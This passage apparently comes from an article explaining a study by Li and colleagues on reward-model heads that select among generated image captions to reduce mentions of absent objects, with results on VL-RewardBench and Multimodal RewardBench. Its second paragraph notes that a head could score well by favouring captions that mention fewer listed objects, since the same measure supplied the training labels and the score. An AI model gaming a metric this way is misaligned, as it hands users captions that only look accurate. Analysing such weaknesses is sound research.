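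The difference between the two tasks explains this. A benchmark pair usually contrasts a sound answer with one that has a noticeable error. Picking among 16 captions from one model means comparing texts that all contain that model's typical mistakes. In a separate test with pairs similar to the benchmark's, the earlier heads preferred an original caption to a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but this didn't help them find the most accurate of 16 real captions.

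The gain is real but narrow, because the same measure of absent objects supplied both the training labels and the final score, and that measure covers only a fixed list of object types. A head could score well by preferring captions that mention fewer of those objects, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether the captions stayed informative. Even with the new head, selection achieved only about a sixth of the possible reduction in absent objects.

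Benchmark scores don't always fall, either. The paper's abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, but the new head gained 0.6 points on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues also continued training the edited-caption head on checked errors instead of starting from scratch. That head scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, up from 68.0%, and lost only 0.1 points on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The caption results come from the smaller model, so it isn't known whether this head also picks better captions.
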